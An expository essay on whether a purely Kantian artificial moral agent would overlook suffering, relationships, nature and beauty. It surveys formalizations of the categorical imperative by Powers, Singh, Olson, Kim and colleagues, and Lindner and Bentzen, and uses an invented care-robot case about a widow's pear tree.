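# Would a purely Kantian artificial moral agent be principled but blind to suffering, relationships, nature and beauty?

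## What a Kantian artificial moral agent is and what it is accused of missing

An artificial moral agent is a machine that represents moral considerations and uses them to choose or judge actions. The term covers software as well as robots, and it does not imply that the machine is conscious or that anyone could fairly blame it. A Kantian artificial moral agent uses the categorical imperative to decide what it may do. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave that name to the supreme principle of morality, a command that binds all rational beings regardless of what they want. Researchers have built parts of such a machine. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, put the principle into a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) gives a logic for the principle's first formula.

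Kant's ethics appeals to people who build machines because it seems to require nothing that machines lack. Erica Neely, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), thinks it "particularly well-suited for AI" because it applies to all rational beings and depends on rationality alone, so an AI might be a Kantian agent whether or not it could feel. A machine also has no selfish interests to distract it, which makes it look a little like an angel. Bojanowski's *Is Perfect AI Angelic?* discusses this comparison. Critics object that a machine that can be moral without feeling may keep every promise and still miss that someone is in pain, that a family is breaking up, or that a garden is alive and beautiful.

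### Four grades of ethical machine

A chess program is already an agent in a modest sense. It picks out the information that matters to the game, works out which moves are permissible and chooses one. Misselhorn (2022) points out in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* that its programmers could not have told it which move to choose, since it plays far better than they do. An artificial moral agent would handle moral information in a similar way.

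The best-known scale for such machines, from James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), has four grades. The lowest is the ethical impact agent, whose actions have good or bad consequences whether or not anyone intended them, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safeguards built into their design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right sum. Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in many kinds of situation, decide what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, can do all this and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity for thoughts that are about something.

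Moor advised engineers to aim for explicit agents, though Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, had already allowed that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. A Kantian machine is an explicit agent. Sanwoolu (2025) classifies one of the first proposals for such a machine, by Thomas Powers, this way, but holds that only a full ethical agent could be a moral agent in Kant's own sense. In 2009 sophisticated explicit agents existed only in fiction, but that is now out of date. Sanwoolu asked Gemini, Google's language model, to reason as a Kantian about a man who bakes bread in an inefficient oven, and Gemini wrote out a maxim and condemned it.

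### The Kantian ideas

Kant's tests apply to maxims, the principles people act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the form of a maxim roughly as: I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E. If two people each give a beggar a coin, one to relieve hunger and the other to impress a companion, they act on different maxims.

Under the first formula of the categorical imperative, the universal law test, you may act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will as a law for everyone. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant applies this test to a man who needs money and considers borrowing it by promising a repayment he knows he will never make. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and it would become impossible to make them. Because nobody can even conceive of the maxim as a universal law,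 there is a strict duty not to act on it, meaning a duty that rules out a particular act.

Kant then considers a man whose life is going well and who would rather not help people in hardship. Kant admits that a world of such people could exist, and might go better than one where everyone talks about benevolence but cheats when he can. But the man cannot will that world, because he may one day need help himself. He therefore has a wide duty to make the happiness of others one of his ends, which leaves open how, when and how much he helps.

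The second formula, the humanity test, is the one most readers find attractive. It requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. "Humanity" here means the capacity to set ends and pursue them by reason. The word "merely" matters because it allows us to use people as means, provided we also treat them as ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a taxi driver with a horse. A passenger may use either to get across town, but must deal with the driver, unlike the horse, in a way the driver could agree to, for instance by paying the agreed fare.

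This rests on Kant's distinction between price and dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it, and dignity if nothing could. Kant reserves dignity for morality and for humanity so far as it is capable of morality. What serves human needs has a market price, and what pleases taste without answering a need has an "affective price". Natural beings without reason have "only a relative worth as means", and Kant calls them "things".

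### The objection

No single author seems to have made the whole objection to the Kantian machine. It combines complaints developed separately by sentimentalists (who base morality on feeling), care ethicists (who centre morality on attention, dependence and responsibility within particular relationships), environmental philosophers, and writers on moral perception. Together, these complaints make a stronger case than any one of them alone.

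Kant wanted a moral philosophy "fully cleansed of everything that might be in any way empirical", one that uses no knowledge of human beings even when it gives them laws. A machine built on that philosophy starts with no information about what hurts people, whom they love or what they find worth looking at. Someone has to put those facts into its maxims. According to Sanwoolu, Jonathan Dancy and Elizabeth Anscombe both objected that the categorical imperative doesn't help with this, because it can only test a maxim that someone has already formulated.

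Even if the agent has the relevant facts, its verdict still depends on whether the maxim could hold as a law and whether it treats a rational being merely as a means. Suffering counts through a wide duty to help others, which leaves open how much help to give. A husband and a stranger are both simply rational beings. Animals and trees are things, and beauty has what Kant calls an affective price. The agent may also reach the right verdict from the wrong motive. Kant imagines a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to the sufferings of others, but who helps them from duty. He finds in this man a worth of character that is "the highest without any comparison". Many people object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we do not think better of help given from duty than of help given from sympathy, especially among friends and family.

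These objections apply more strongly to a machine than to a person. A human Kantian also has sympathy and an upbringing, which make up for some of what the principles miss. Misselhorn notes that artificial moral agents so far feel neither compassion nor guilt, so they are typically like the cold helper in Kant's example, who is unusual among people. The consistency that defenders value would then mean that the machine overlooks the same thing every time.

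Misselhorn discusses a case that Alex Leveringhaus uses to argue against autonomous weapons. The rules of war permit a soldier to shoot a naked enemy soldier, but the soldier might hold fire on seeing a vulnerable fellow human, whereas a machine would kill without hesitation. The example has force, but Misselhorn argues that a capacity to relent is not valuable in every situation, since Leveringhaus himself would not let a hostage-taking bank robber get away out of compassion.

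Part of the charge would also apply to any machine that runs on one moral theory. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) criticises even supposedly pluralist systems for applying a single moral perspective to each decision. Its example is a care-home resident with severe cognitive impairment who physically resists essential treatment, endangering himself and people nearby. A machine designed to minimise harm would sedate him at once, at the risk of psychological damage and loss of dignity. The oversight here comes from consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. A Kantian might expect to do better, but Kant ties dignity to the capacity for morality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts objections about the moral standing of people with severe cognitive disabilities among the most important criticisms of his theory.

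### Ruth's pear tree

In an invented example, a care robot serves Ruth, a recent widow. Her son wants to cut down an old pear tree that keeps the light out of her house. Her husband planted the tree, birds nest in it, and it is beautiful. In version A, the son asks the robot to have the tree cut down without telling Ruth. In version B, Ruth hears the truth and reluctantly agrees, to please her son. In each version, the robot has to decide whether to help.

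Version A involves concealment, a familiar topic for Kantians. In version B, nothing is concealed and Ruth has said yes, so anyone who still thinks the robot should hesitate must point to her grief, what is happening between mother and son, the birds, or the tree itself.

### Three ways to be blind

The robot could miss these things in different ways, and each needs a different repair. One is a missing input, where the robot's description of the situation leaves out the relevant feature. For example, it may record that a tree blocks a window but not who planted the tree. Moor worried about this kind of failure, writing that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs or fail to appreciate them. He proposed giving the robot a theory of human needs, including the behaviour to watch for, so that it could infer those needs without feeling empathy.

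With a missing weight, the machine's record is complete, including the husband, the nest and the blossom, but no entry could change its verdict. Better sensors would not help, because the problem is what the machine's principles allow to count.

A missing response is a failure of manner or feeling even though the verdict is right. For example, the robot might make the correct decision about the tree but tell Ruth in a flat, impersonal tone.

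### Three Kantian agents

"Purely Kantian" is as loose a phrase as "blind". A bare Kantian agent runs only the two formal tests. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) describes a design close to this, with two fixed principles, one for each formula, that cannot be modified and leave animals out. To make modelling easier, the paper reduces the humanity principle to the claim that it is bad to treat people as mere means. This omits the other half of Kant's sentence, about always also treating people as ends, which Kant draws on when he argues for the duty to help. So some of the blindness that critics trace to Kant may come from programmers' simplifications.

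A full Kantian agent follows the whole of Kant's ethics, including his later account of virtues such as beneficence, gratitude, sociability and forgiveness. It would also have to accommodate changes in his tone. In the *Groundwork*, Kant declares that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations, but in the later *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* he calls natural inclinations good and the wish to root them out harmful and blameworthy. He also qualifies his demand for purity by adding that moral laws require "a power of judgment sharpened through experience" to tell where they apply. *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* defends a Kantian virtue of compassion that has less to do with feeling than we might think. If that is right, a machine's lack of feeling may matter less than it seems.

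A revised Kantian agent follows later philosophers who amend Kant. Christine Korsgaard argues that because we value things, we must value ourselves as ends, and that this commits us to valuing all animals as ends. Barbara Herman proposes that people learn "rules of moral salience" as they grow up, which help them notice the morally important features of a situation before they have a maxim to test. Sanwoolu likes the idea but finds no solid basis in Kant's text for Herman's claim that these rules rest on the moral law. There is probably no sharp answer to how many such amendments an agent can adopt and still be *purely* Kantian.

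There is little reason to expect the same answer for all nine combinations of the three agents and three kinds of blindness. For example, the bare agent treats the birds in the pear tree as things with no moral weight of their own. The full agent can count them only through duties it owes to human beings, while an agent revised along Korsgaard's lines gives them moral weight of their own.

The agents compare differently in the case of Ruth's grief. The full agent has a duty to make her happiness one of its ends, but that duty doesn't help her if the robot's record omits her husband's death. Adding duties doesn't supply missing information unless they come with some training in what to notice, as Herman's rules do. Which response is missing depends on what Ruth needed. Any of the three kinds of machine might learn tact, but if she needed someone to be sorry with her, it is hard to see how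 more duties would help.

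## Testing whether a principle could be a universal law

To apply the universal law test, an agent states its maxim, imagines a world in which everyone acts on it, and looks for a contradiction between that world and its own plan to act on the maxim there. The test doesn't require a list of forbidden acts, so it seems a programmer could write it down.

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011, first published in 2006), Powers considers what kind of reasoning a computer would need to test whether a principle could be a universal law. Powers asks only for "a simulacrum of ethical deliberation" and allows that a great many humans may do no better.

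In the simplest of his three options, plain consistency, the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts and rejects any maxim that produces a contradiction. This method has difficulty with rules that hold only for the most part, because in strict logic a single exception refutes a rule. McDonald (2022) explains the problem in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* with an example from Powers. Kant condemns suicide out of self-love by adding the principle that the purpose of self-love is to further life. But such principles have exceptions, and even Kant might let someone die to save people they love.

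Powers's second option is therefore commonsense reasoning in a "nonmonotonic" logic, where new information can cancel a conclusion without refuting the rule behind it. For example, we conclude that a bird can fly, but drop that conclusion when we learn that it is a penguin. The last option is coherence, where the machine responds to a new maxim by revising its whole set of maxims until they fit together, roughly as a careful thinker revises their beliefs after acquiring a surprising new one.

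Later programs mostly deduce their verdicts from stated facts and still have trouble with exceptions. Their programmers first had to decide what Kant meant by a contradiction.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes three readings and finds wording in Kant that supports each of them.

On the logical reading, the act becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. Kant's false promiser, for instance, has to imagine people making a kind of promise that no longer exists. This test works well for acts that depend on a convention, but not for killing, which remains possible however many people do it. Korsgaard adapts an example from Paul Dietrichson in which a mother, to get enough sleep, kills a baby that cries more than average at night. A world where all such mothers did this would be horrible, but we can conceive of it. Dietrichson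 replied that nobody could *will* such a world, which is how Kant argues for helping others. But that argument produces only wide duties, and the duty not to kill a child is strict.

On the teleological reading, instincts and kinds of action have natural purposes, and a maxim fails if its universal use would make one of them unfit for its purpose. The maxim of suicide from self-love fails because self-love exists to keep us alive. Korsgaard objects that a person who wants to die has no reason to care whether this instinct serves its purpose. In his version, H. J. Paton instead assumes that rational agents aim at a harmony of all human purposes, but a defender of this version must then show that the harmony needs promises.

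Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve the agent's own purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. Someone who makes a false promise to get cash wills to use the promise for that end, while also willing a world in which such a promise couldn't get him any. The test therefore rules out acts that work only because most people don't do them.

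This reading also answers two old objections. Hegel objected that a world without deposits or promises contains no contradiction. That is true, but the cheat needs the practice he exploits. F. H. Bradley objected that "succour the poor" would fail the test, because if everyone did it there would be no poor people left to help. But the helper wanted to relieve poverty, so that result would achieve his aim.

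Killing is still a difficult case for the universal law test. Korsgaard imagines someone who murders a rival for a job. If everyone did this, whoever wanted the murderer's job would murder him in turn, and he would lose the job he killed for. She calls the example silly but thinks it makes a serious point, that to want something is to want to be secure in having it. The argument fails when someone kills from revenge or hatred, because such a killer wants only the death and would get it however many other people did the same. Korsgaard says the humanity test deals with these cases easily, but that doesn't help a machine that runs only the universal law test.

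Both main programs use the practical reading, because it covers promises and at least some killings with one notion of contradiction. It also suits a computer, since a program can store facts about which acts cause which results. The programmer doesn't need a catalogue of natural purposes, because the maxim already states the relevant purpose. Singh considers the debate over the right reading close to settled. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, disagrees and argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, thinks the usual talk of "universalizability" neglects the words "at the same time" in Kant's formula.

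The practical reading, whatever its merits as an interpretation of Kant, bears on the charge of blindness because the test then considers only whether the agent's own purpose would fail.

### Singh's theorem prover

Singh starts from a logic of obligation whose basic sentences have the form "A is obligatory in context B". An obligation can lapse when the context changes, which is how Singh answers Powers's worry about exceptions. The program adds the universal law test to this logic as an axiom, in about a hundred lines of code.

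A maxim in this system is a triple (C, A, G), which means "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G." Singh then defines three terms.

- An agent *wills* a maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, the agent does A.
- A maxim is *effective* for an agent if the goal comes about when the agent wills the maxim and not otherwise.
- A maxim is *not universalizable* if it stops being effective when everyone wills it.

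The axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. The "well-formed" condition excludes maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", where the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Singh found that applying the axiom to these maxims makes the logic inconsistent, and suggests a philosophical reason to exclude them, which is that nobody could use such a maxim to guide what they do.

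Critics of Kant have often said that his ban on lying would also ban jokes. Singh defines a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires somebody to believe it. A joke has the same act, but its goal doesn't require belief. The program also needs one fact about the world, which is that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. It then proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. Because the two maxims differ only in their goals, a system that evaluated only acts could not have told them apart.

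In the more famous case of the murderer at the door, Bill comes looking for Sara, whom he means to kill, and you know she is in the house. Korsgaard argues that you may lie to him. Bill must be hiding his intentions, she says, so your maxim is one of lying to a liar. Since he thinks you don't know what he intends, he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. Singh gives the program three assumptions from this argument, and it proves that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the code, the assumptions were too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof doesn't use them. So the program reaches Korsgaard's verdict without using her reasoning. As Singh reports, her argument no longer applies if the murderer announces his intentions honestly. Korsgaard thinks you should then refuse to answer.

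Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formalization is faithful to Kant and ran them on three systems: the plain logic with no Kantian axiom, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization, and the new program.

| Test | Plain logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Kantian axiom adds something to the plain logic | No | Yes | Yes |
| What obliges one person obliges everyone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | No | No | Yes |
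| A duty to do A and B equals a duty to do A plus a duty to do B | No | No | Yes |
| The system prohibits acts that not everyone could do | No | No | Yes |
| The system judges full maxims and not bare acts | No | No | Yes |
| It can prohibit acts that rest on a convention, such as false promising | No | No | Yes |
| It can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | No | No | Yes |

The perfect score is limited evidence of success because Singh used the same tests to guide the programming, so they work better as a specification than as an evaluation. Kroy's result is still informative. His central idea, that an act permissible for someone is permissible for everyone, secures impartiality between persons but prohibits neither false promises nor murder. None of the eight tests concerns a duty to help anyone.

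### Olson's logic

The computer scientist Taylor Olson goes further in this direction. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* presents a logic called FULL, short for Formula of the Universal Law Logic, which can derive wide duties as well as strict ones. A maxim has the form For(act, purpose). Olson deliberately leaves out the circumstances, because an agent could tailor them to get the verdict it wants. The running example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers a false promise to her friend Jan:

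For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

Some of the rules say what it is to will something:

- If you will a thing, you do not will its opposite.
- If you will a thing, you will whatever it entails.
- Willing anything at all has necessary conditions. Olson names being alive as one and leaves the list open.

Others connect maxims to the world through cause and effect. If you act on a maxim, you do the act, will the purpose, and believe the act helps bring the purpose about, because a rational agent wouldn't otherwise choose it as a means.

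Next comes the step that turns Karli's private plan into a law. It can't be a law that everyone makes false promises to Jan, so the names have to go. The logic replaces the agent, and anything else named in the purpose, with "every", and replaces whatever appears only in the act with "some". Karli's maxim becomes:

∀a₁: Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂: Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))

In English, the universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. A maxim is permissible if and only if the agent can will both the maxim and the law that universalizes it without contradiction. If the system can't prove that a maxim is permissible, it treats it as impermissible.

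To judge Karli, the system needs three facts for its proof: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise to repay gets you the money only if the lender believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

1. Karli wills the universal law. Since somebody else wants travel money, she wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
2. In that world nobody believes promises to repay, and she wills this too.
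3. Promises to repay therefore don't bring anyone travel money, and Karli wills that her own doesn't either.
4. Because her will is consistent, she does not will that her false promise causes her to have the money.
5. But she also wills her maxim, and so she does will that her false promise causes her to have the money.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

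The third fact is the proof's weak point. Taken literally, it means that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Karli's false promise would then fail even if nobody copied her, and the system could derive the contradiction without universalizing anything. In reality, people still trust promises even though many people lie, which is why liars can benefit from lying. Olson acknowledges this difficulty, which Powers had raised, and proposes adding quantifiers for "few" and "most". Until someone adds them, the proof reaches the right verdict from an overly strong premise, and Powers's problem of exceptions remains.

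The proof about murder does need the universal law. Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, to get the job and hold it securely. If her maxim were a universal law, anyone who wanted the job instead of Karli would murder her. Her plan would then not give her a secure job, and the contradiction follows as before. Olson contrasts this with a case where Karli is a surgeon who cuts into Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. Cutting still saves lives when every surgeon does it, so the maxim is permissible, even though Karli puts a knife into Jan in both cases.

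### What the formal test provides

These systems do much of what admirers of Kantian machines want. With the names removed, Karli can't claim a permission that she would deny to someone else with the same plan and purpose. The verdict also depends on why she acts. Olson complains that systems which judge only actions can't distinguish between a company that cuts pollution out of duty and one that does so for publicity.

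Someone who doubts a verdict can also inspect the proof, because Isabelle, the theorem prover Singh used, lists the facts behind each result. Singh compares this with Delphi, a neural network trained on people's moral judgements. Early versions of Delphi approved of genocide if it made everyone happy, and nobody could explain why. With the proof about Karli, by contrast, a reader can find the suspicious premise in a few minutes.

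However, judging like cases alike is a weak requirement. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, treats two of Kant's demands as quite different. The first is that conditions which justify an act for me must justify it for anyone in those conditions. The second is the formula of universal law. A machine could satisfy the first while ignoring everyone's pain equally.

### Checking the imagined world against the real one

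Singh and Olson both enter the background facts by hand. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose to get them by observation. In their system, a principle from philosophy yields a "test proposition" for each plan of action, and machine learning or a survey helps to establish whether the proposition is true. They want to avoid deriving what people ought to do from what people actually do, a mistake they find in systems that learn ethics from human behaviour.

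A plan has the form C(a) ⇒ A(a), which means that agent a takes reasons C to justify act A. The plan passes if:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The diamond stands for what *a* can rationally believe, and P for what is physically possible. So *a* must be able to believe that everyone could have this plan while *a*'s own reasons still hold and *a* still acts. Suppose I steal a watch from an open display because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone did so, the shop would install security and I could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. An ambulance driver, or the designer of the ambulance's software, might plan to use the siren on every trip to arrive sooner. That plan also fails if observation shows that other drivers would learn to ignore sirens. The machine need not be a moral agent for the test to apply. In an earlier version, *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine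 Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018), the agent is the human programmer, who must be able to justify the rules that go into the machine.

One of McDonald's two main criticisms of this test is that it is too hard for a computer, which would have to judge what is rational to believe and imagine a world that doesn't exist. That doubt was reasonable in 2022 but is now dated, because language models such as Gemini can reason about what would happen if everyone acted on a maxim.

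His other criticism has held up better. The formula checks only whether a world in which everyone has the plan is possible. A world in which nobody helps anyone is possible, so a plan to ignore people in need passes, although Kant rejected such a plan because we cannot *will* that world.

Kim and colleagues have two further principles that might rule it out. One requires an agent to respect other people's autonomy by not interfering with their ethical plans without informed consent. The other requires the agent to choose, from the plans that pass the remaining tests, one that it can rationally believe will produce at least as much total utility as any other. A machine that counted people's pain in its measure of utility would have a reason to help them. But its concern for suffering would then come from the utility principle, not the universal law test.

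McDonald thinks that all three principles together still permit bad plans. In his case "Lock", a driver buys an autonomous car under a contract that keeps the doors locked unless the driver is about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. The driver has consented, everyone could sign such a contract, and it maximizes utility. In "Veer", everyone agrees that when a crash looks inevitable, a car may steer into a group of pedestrians if there are fewer of them than people in the car. McDonald says that "Lock" treats the driver's future self merely as a means, and "Veer" does the same to bystanders. He proposes the humanity test as a remedy, though he doubts that a machine could make the moral distinction between a person and a thing.

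### The proof that one must help others

Olson gives a proof for the case that Kim and colleagues' formula misses. Karli's maxim is now "I will not help others in order to have time for leisure". The background facts are that everyone wills leisure time and that no rational agent can stay alive without someone else's help at some point. Olson supports the second fact by pointing out that we need care as infants and doctors when we are sick.

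The universal law is that everyone who wills leisure never helps anyone. Since everyone does will leisure, nobody in that world helps Karli, so she is not alive. By willing the law, she therefore wills a world in which she is dead. But willing anything requires being alive, so she also wills that she is alive. Because this is a contradiction, Karli must help somebody.

The argument is logically neat. It uses the same reasoning as the false promise case and correctly classifies the duty to help as a wide one, because the purpose that fails is one that any will must have, not the particular one in Karli's maxim. But the person who gets the help hardly figures in the premises, which cover Karli's leisure, life and need of others but not whether anyone else is hungry, frightened or in pain.

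The form of the duty is also odd. Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose when omitting it for that purpose is impermissible, so the formal conclusion is that Karli must help some agent *for leisure time*, the purpose she started with. Olson also says that a duty of this kind commands the agent to adopt the necessary end that the universal law would have thwarted. Here that end is Karli's own survival, whereas in Kant's own version it is other people's happiness. Karli could satisfy the formal version by helping one person once, even if others need help more and that person isn't in distress.

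This blindness is a missing weight rather than a missing input, because the verdict depends on the agent's need and not on the sufferer's. If we tell the system that Jan is in agony, the proof and Karli's duty stay the same, since no rule connects Jan's agony with Karli's will. But if Karli could live without anyone's help, the proof would fail because its second premise would be false, even though Jan would be in just as much agony.

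Olson could reply in two ways. First, Karli could adopt the maxim of helping Jan in order to relieve Jan's pain. That maxim would pass the test, since help still relieves pain when everyone gives it, but nothing in the logic requires Karli to have that purpose. Second, being alive is only the first item on an open list of things that willing requires. Korsgaard suggests two more, that the will should be generally effective in pursuing its ends and free to adopt new ones. Both depend on other people's cooperation, so adding them would broaden Karli's duty by giving her reasons to support people's projects as well as their survival. But each addition is still something that Karli's own will needs. Jan would benefit because Karli can't consistently will a world without help, and the argument would be the same if Jan felt nothing.

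The murder proof works similarly. Jan's death counts against the plan only because Karli would lose her job if murder were a general practice. These proofs do explain what is unfair about Karli's conduct, since she relies on others to show a restraint that she doesn't show herself. But most people would say that murdering Jan is wrong mainly because of what it does to Jan.

### Cutting down the pear tree in secret

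In version A of the pear tree case, Ruth's son asks the care robot to have the tree cut down without telling her. The robot's maxim might be "I will have the tree cut down without telling Ruth, so that it is gone before she can object." The maxim could be worded in other ways, and choosing among them is itself a problem.

The robot now imagines a world where everyone who wants to remove something its owner would defend does so without telling the owner. Owners would soon stop leaving such matters to relatives and household robots, and would check what their robots had ordered. Tree surgeons would telephone the owner before starting work. Ruth would hear of the plan in time to object, so secrecy would no longer succeed. Similarly, the thief can steal the watch only because the shop still trusts its customers. A robot that applies only the universal law test should therefore refuse the son's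 request, which seems right.

The robot would refuse just as firmly if Ruth's son wanted to get rid of a broken shed that she was too stubborn to part with. This is partly a merit, because Ruth should have a say about her own shed. But the tree, unlike the shed, was planted by her late husband and has birds nesting in it. The robot could leave the marriage, the nest and the blossom out of its description of the tree, and every step of its reasoning would still hold.

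## Testing whether people are treated as ends

The universal law test led the robot to refuse the secret felling, and the only fact it needed about Ruth was that she would object. The humanity test requires more information because it depends on what an action does to particular people and what the agent wants to achieve by it. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned this test into a working program. They restate Kant's formula as a rule that if an action treats someone as a means, for better or worse, it must also treat that person as an end. They call this a rational reconstruction of Kant's main ideas and say they weren't aiming at a correct interpretation of his text.

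The program belongs to HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library that contains several rival moral principles. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) introduced the library and argued that a robot should have more than one moral theory, partly so that it can hesitate and ask a human when the theories conflict. A purely Kantian agent would use only one of these principles, which isn't how the library's designers meant it to be used.

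### How the program represents a situation

To describe a situation, a programmer lists the actions open to the agent, any background conditions, the possible consequences and the goals of each action. Another list contains the "moral patients", the persons whom the agent must consider, including itself. A set of equations then states what causes what. For example, somebody presses a light switch in order to read a book:

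lightOn := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken

canReadBook := lightOn

In the model, the light goes on if somebody presses the switch and the bulb isn't broken, and the person can read if the light is on. Each of these conditions is either true or false. To find out whether pressing the switch causes the reading, the program sets "press" to false and checks whether the reading disappears. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that this simple notion of cause fails when a harm has two sufficient causes. If someone shoots a man who is about to die of poison, the shot doesn't count as a cause of his death, because he would have died without it.

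The programmer also fills in a table of who is affected. Each row lists an action or consequence, a patient, and a plus or a minus. The row (canReadBook, reader, +) means that being able to read is good for the reader.

Lindner and Bentzen use this table to define treating someone as an end. They give two numbered definitions of treating someone as a means, referred to here as narrow and broad.

- **End:** at least one goal of the action affects the patient positively, and no goal affects the patient negatively.
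- **Means, narrow reading:** the action, or something it causes, affects the patient and also helps to cause one of the goals.
- **Means, broad reading:** the action, or anything it causes, affects the patient.

The program permits an action if and only if this formula is true:

⋀ₚ (Means(p) → End(p))

That is, for every patient p, if the agent treats p as a means, it also treats p as an end. The narrow reading is closer to what we ordinarily mean by using people. Lindner and Bentzen say the broad reading is probably closer to what some people expect of a Kantian, and they leave the choice to whoever builds the model.

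### Flowers, loans and trolleys

Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is. Alice's happiness affects Alice and helps to cause Bob's goal, so he treats her as a means. But his goal, Celia's happiness, doesn't benefit Alice, so he doesn't treat her as an end. The program therefore forbids the gift, even though nobody is worse off. Lindner and Bentzen point out that utilitarianism would permit it, and so would the principle of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect of a good action but never as a means.

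The humanity test detects something here that a machine looking only for suffering would miss, but it is less clear whether this justifies a prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* raises the possibility that using someone in this way is typically a bad attitude and not a wrong act, which seems a fair description of Bob. The programmer also only has to add Alice's happiness to the list of goals for the program to permit the gift. In a human being that might be a change of heart, but in a robot it is one more entry in a list, and the program doesn't check whether the new goal would ever change what the robot does.

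The demand is broad, though. Lindner and Bentzen note that a passenger must count the taxi driver's earnings among her goals, and that someone who fights off a murderer must have the goal that the murderer stays out of jail.

In Lindner and Bentzen's version of Kant's false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and means to keep the money forever. Both the borrowing and Bob's goal affect Alice badly, so the program forbids the act on both readings. It also forbids suicide in a case where Bob is in such pain that he wants to die. In the model, his death is the only consequence and the only goal, and Lindner and Bentzen argue that he can't benefit from a goal that destroys him. The program permits him to amputate a leg to survive, because he benefits from surviving. The suicide model leaves out Bob's pain, which is his whole reason for wanting to die. If a programmer added the end of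 his pain as a consequence that is good for him, and made that the goal, the same rule would permit the suicide.

The two readings give different verdicts on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and the agent can pull a lever to send it down a track where it will kill one. On the narrow reading, the agent doesn't use the one person, because the five would be saved even if that person survived, so the program permits pulling the lever. On the broad reading, the program forbids it, because the death is a consequence that affects someone who benefits from none of the agent's goals. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, adds that both readings permit doing nothing.

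Kantian philosophers haven't settled this case either. In *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, Kleingeld (2020) appeals to the ban on using people merely as means to distinguish pulling the lever from pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Her approach is close to the narrow reading. *Kantian Trolleyology* examines six Kantian approaches, including hers, and finds serious difficulties with each.

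The verdict also depends on where the programmer attaches the minus. The trolley model attaches it to the one person's death, whereas the loan and amputation models attach it to the action itself. If the programmer attached it to pulling the lever, the pull would both affect the one person and save the five. The narrow reading would then forbid the pull too, although the facts would be the same.

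### The drowning woman and the wasted talent

Alice is drowning after an accident, and Bob, who has everything he needs, can either rescue her or refrain. The equation is:

drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue

Refraining doesn't appear in it. If the program sets both "refrain" and "rescue" to false, Alice still drowns, so refraining doesn't count as a cause of her death. Bob isn't treating her as a means on either reading, and the program permits him to walk away. Lindner and colleagues had already deliberately designed their models so that refraining never directly causes harm, although it may let harm happen.

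This is correct as an account of *using* people. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, observes that a person who lets someone drown isn't using them, and that Kant says the same of the man who refuses to help anyone. She adds that this man still violates the humanity formula, because it also requires us to promote humanity as an end. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* replies that if the ban on mere use covers only the people we use, then so does the demand to treat people as ends, and the formula would give us no positive duties to anyone else. Whatever Kant intended, the program limits the demand in this way. It checks whether Bob treats Alice as an end only after finding that he has treated her as a means.

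Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", based on Kant's remark that everyone should try to further the ends of others as far as he can. Among the actions that pass the humanity test, the agent must choose one whose goals benefit the most patients. Rescuing Alice benefits one person and refraining benefits nobody, so Bob must rescue her.

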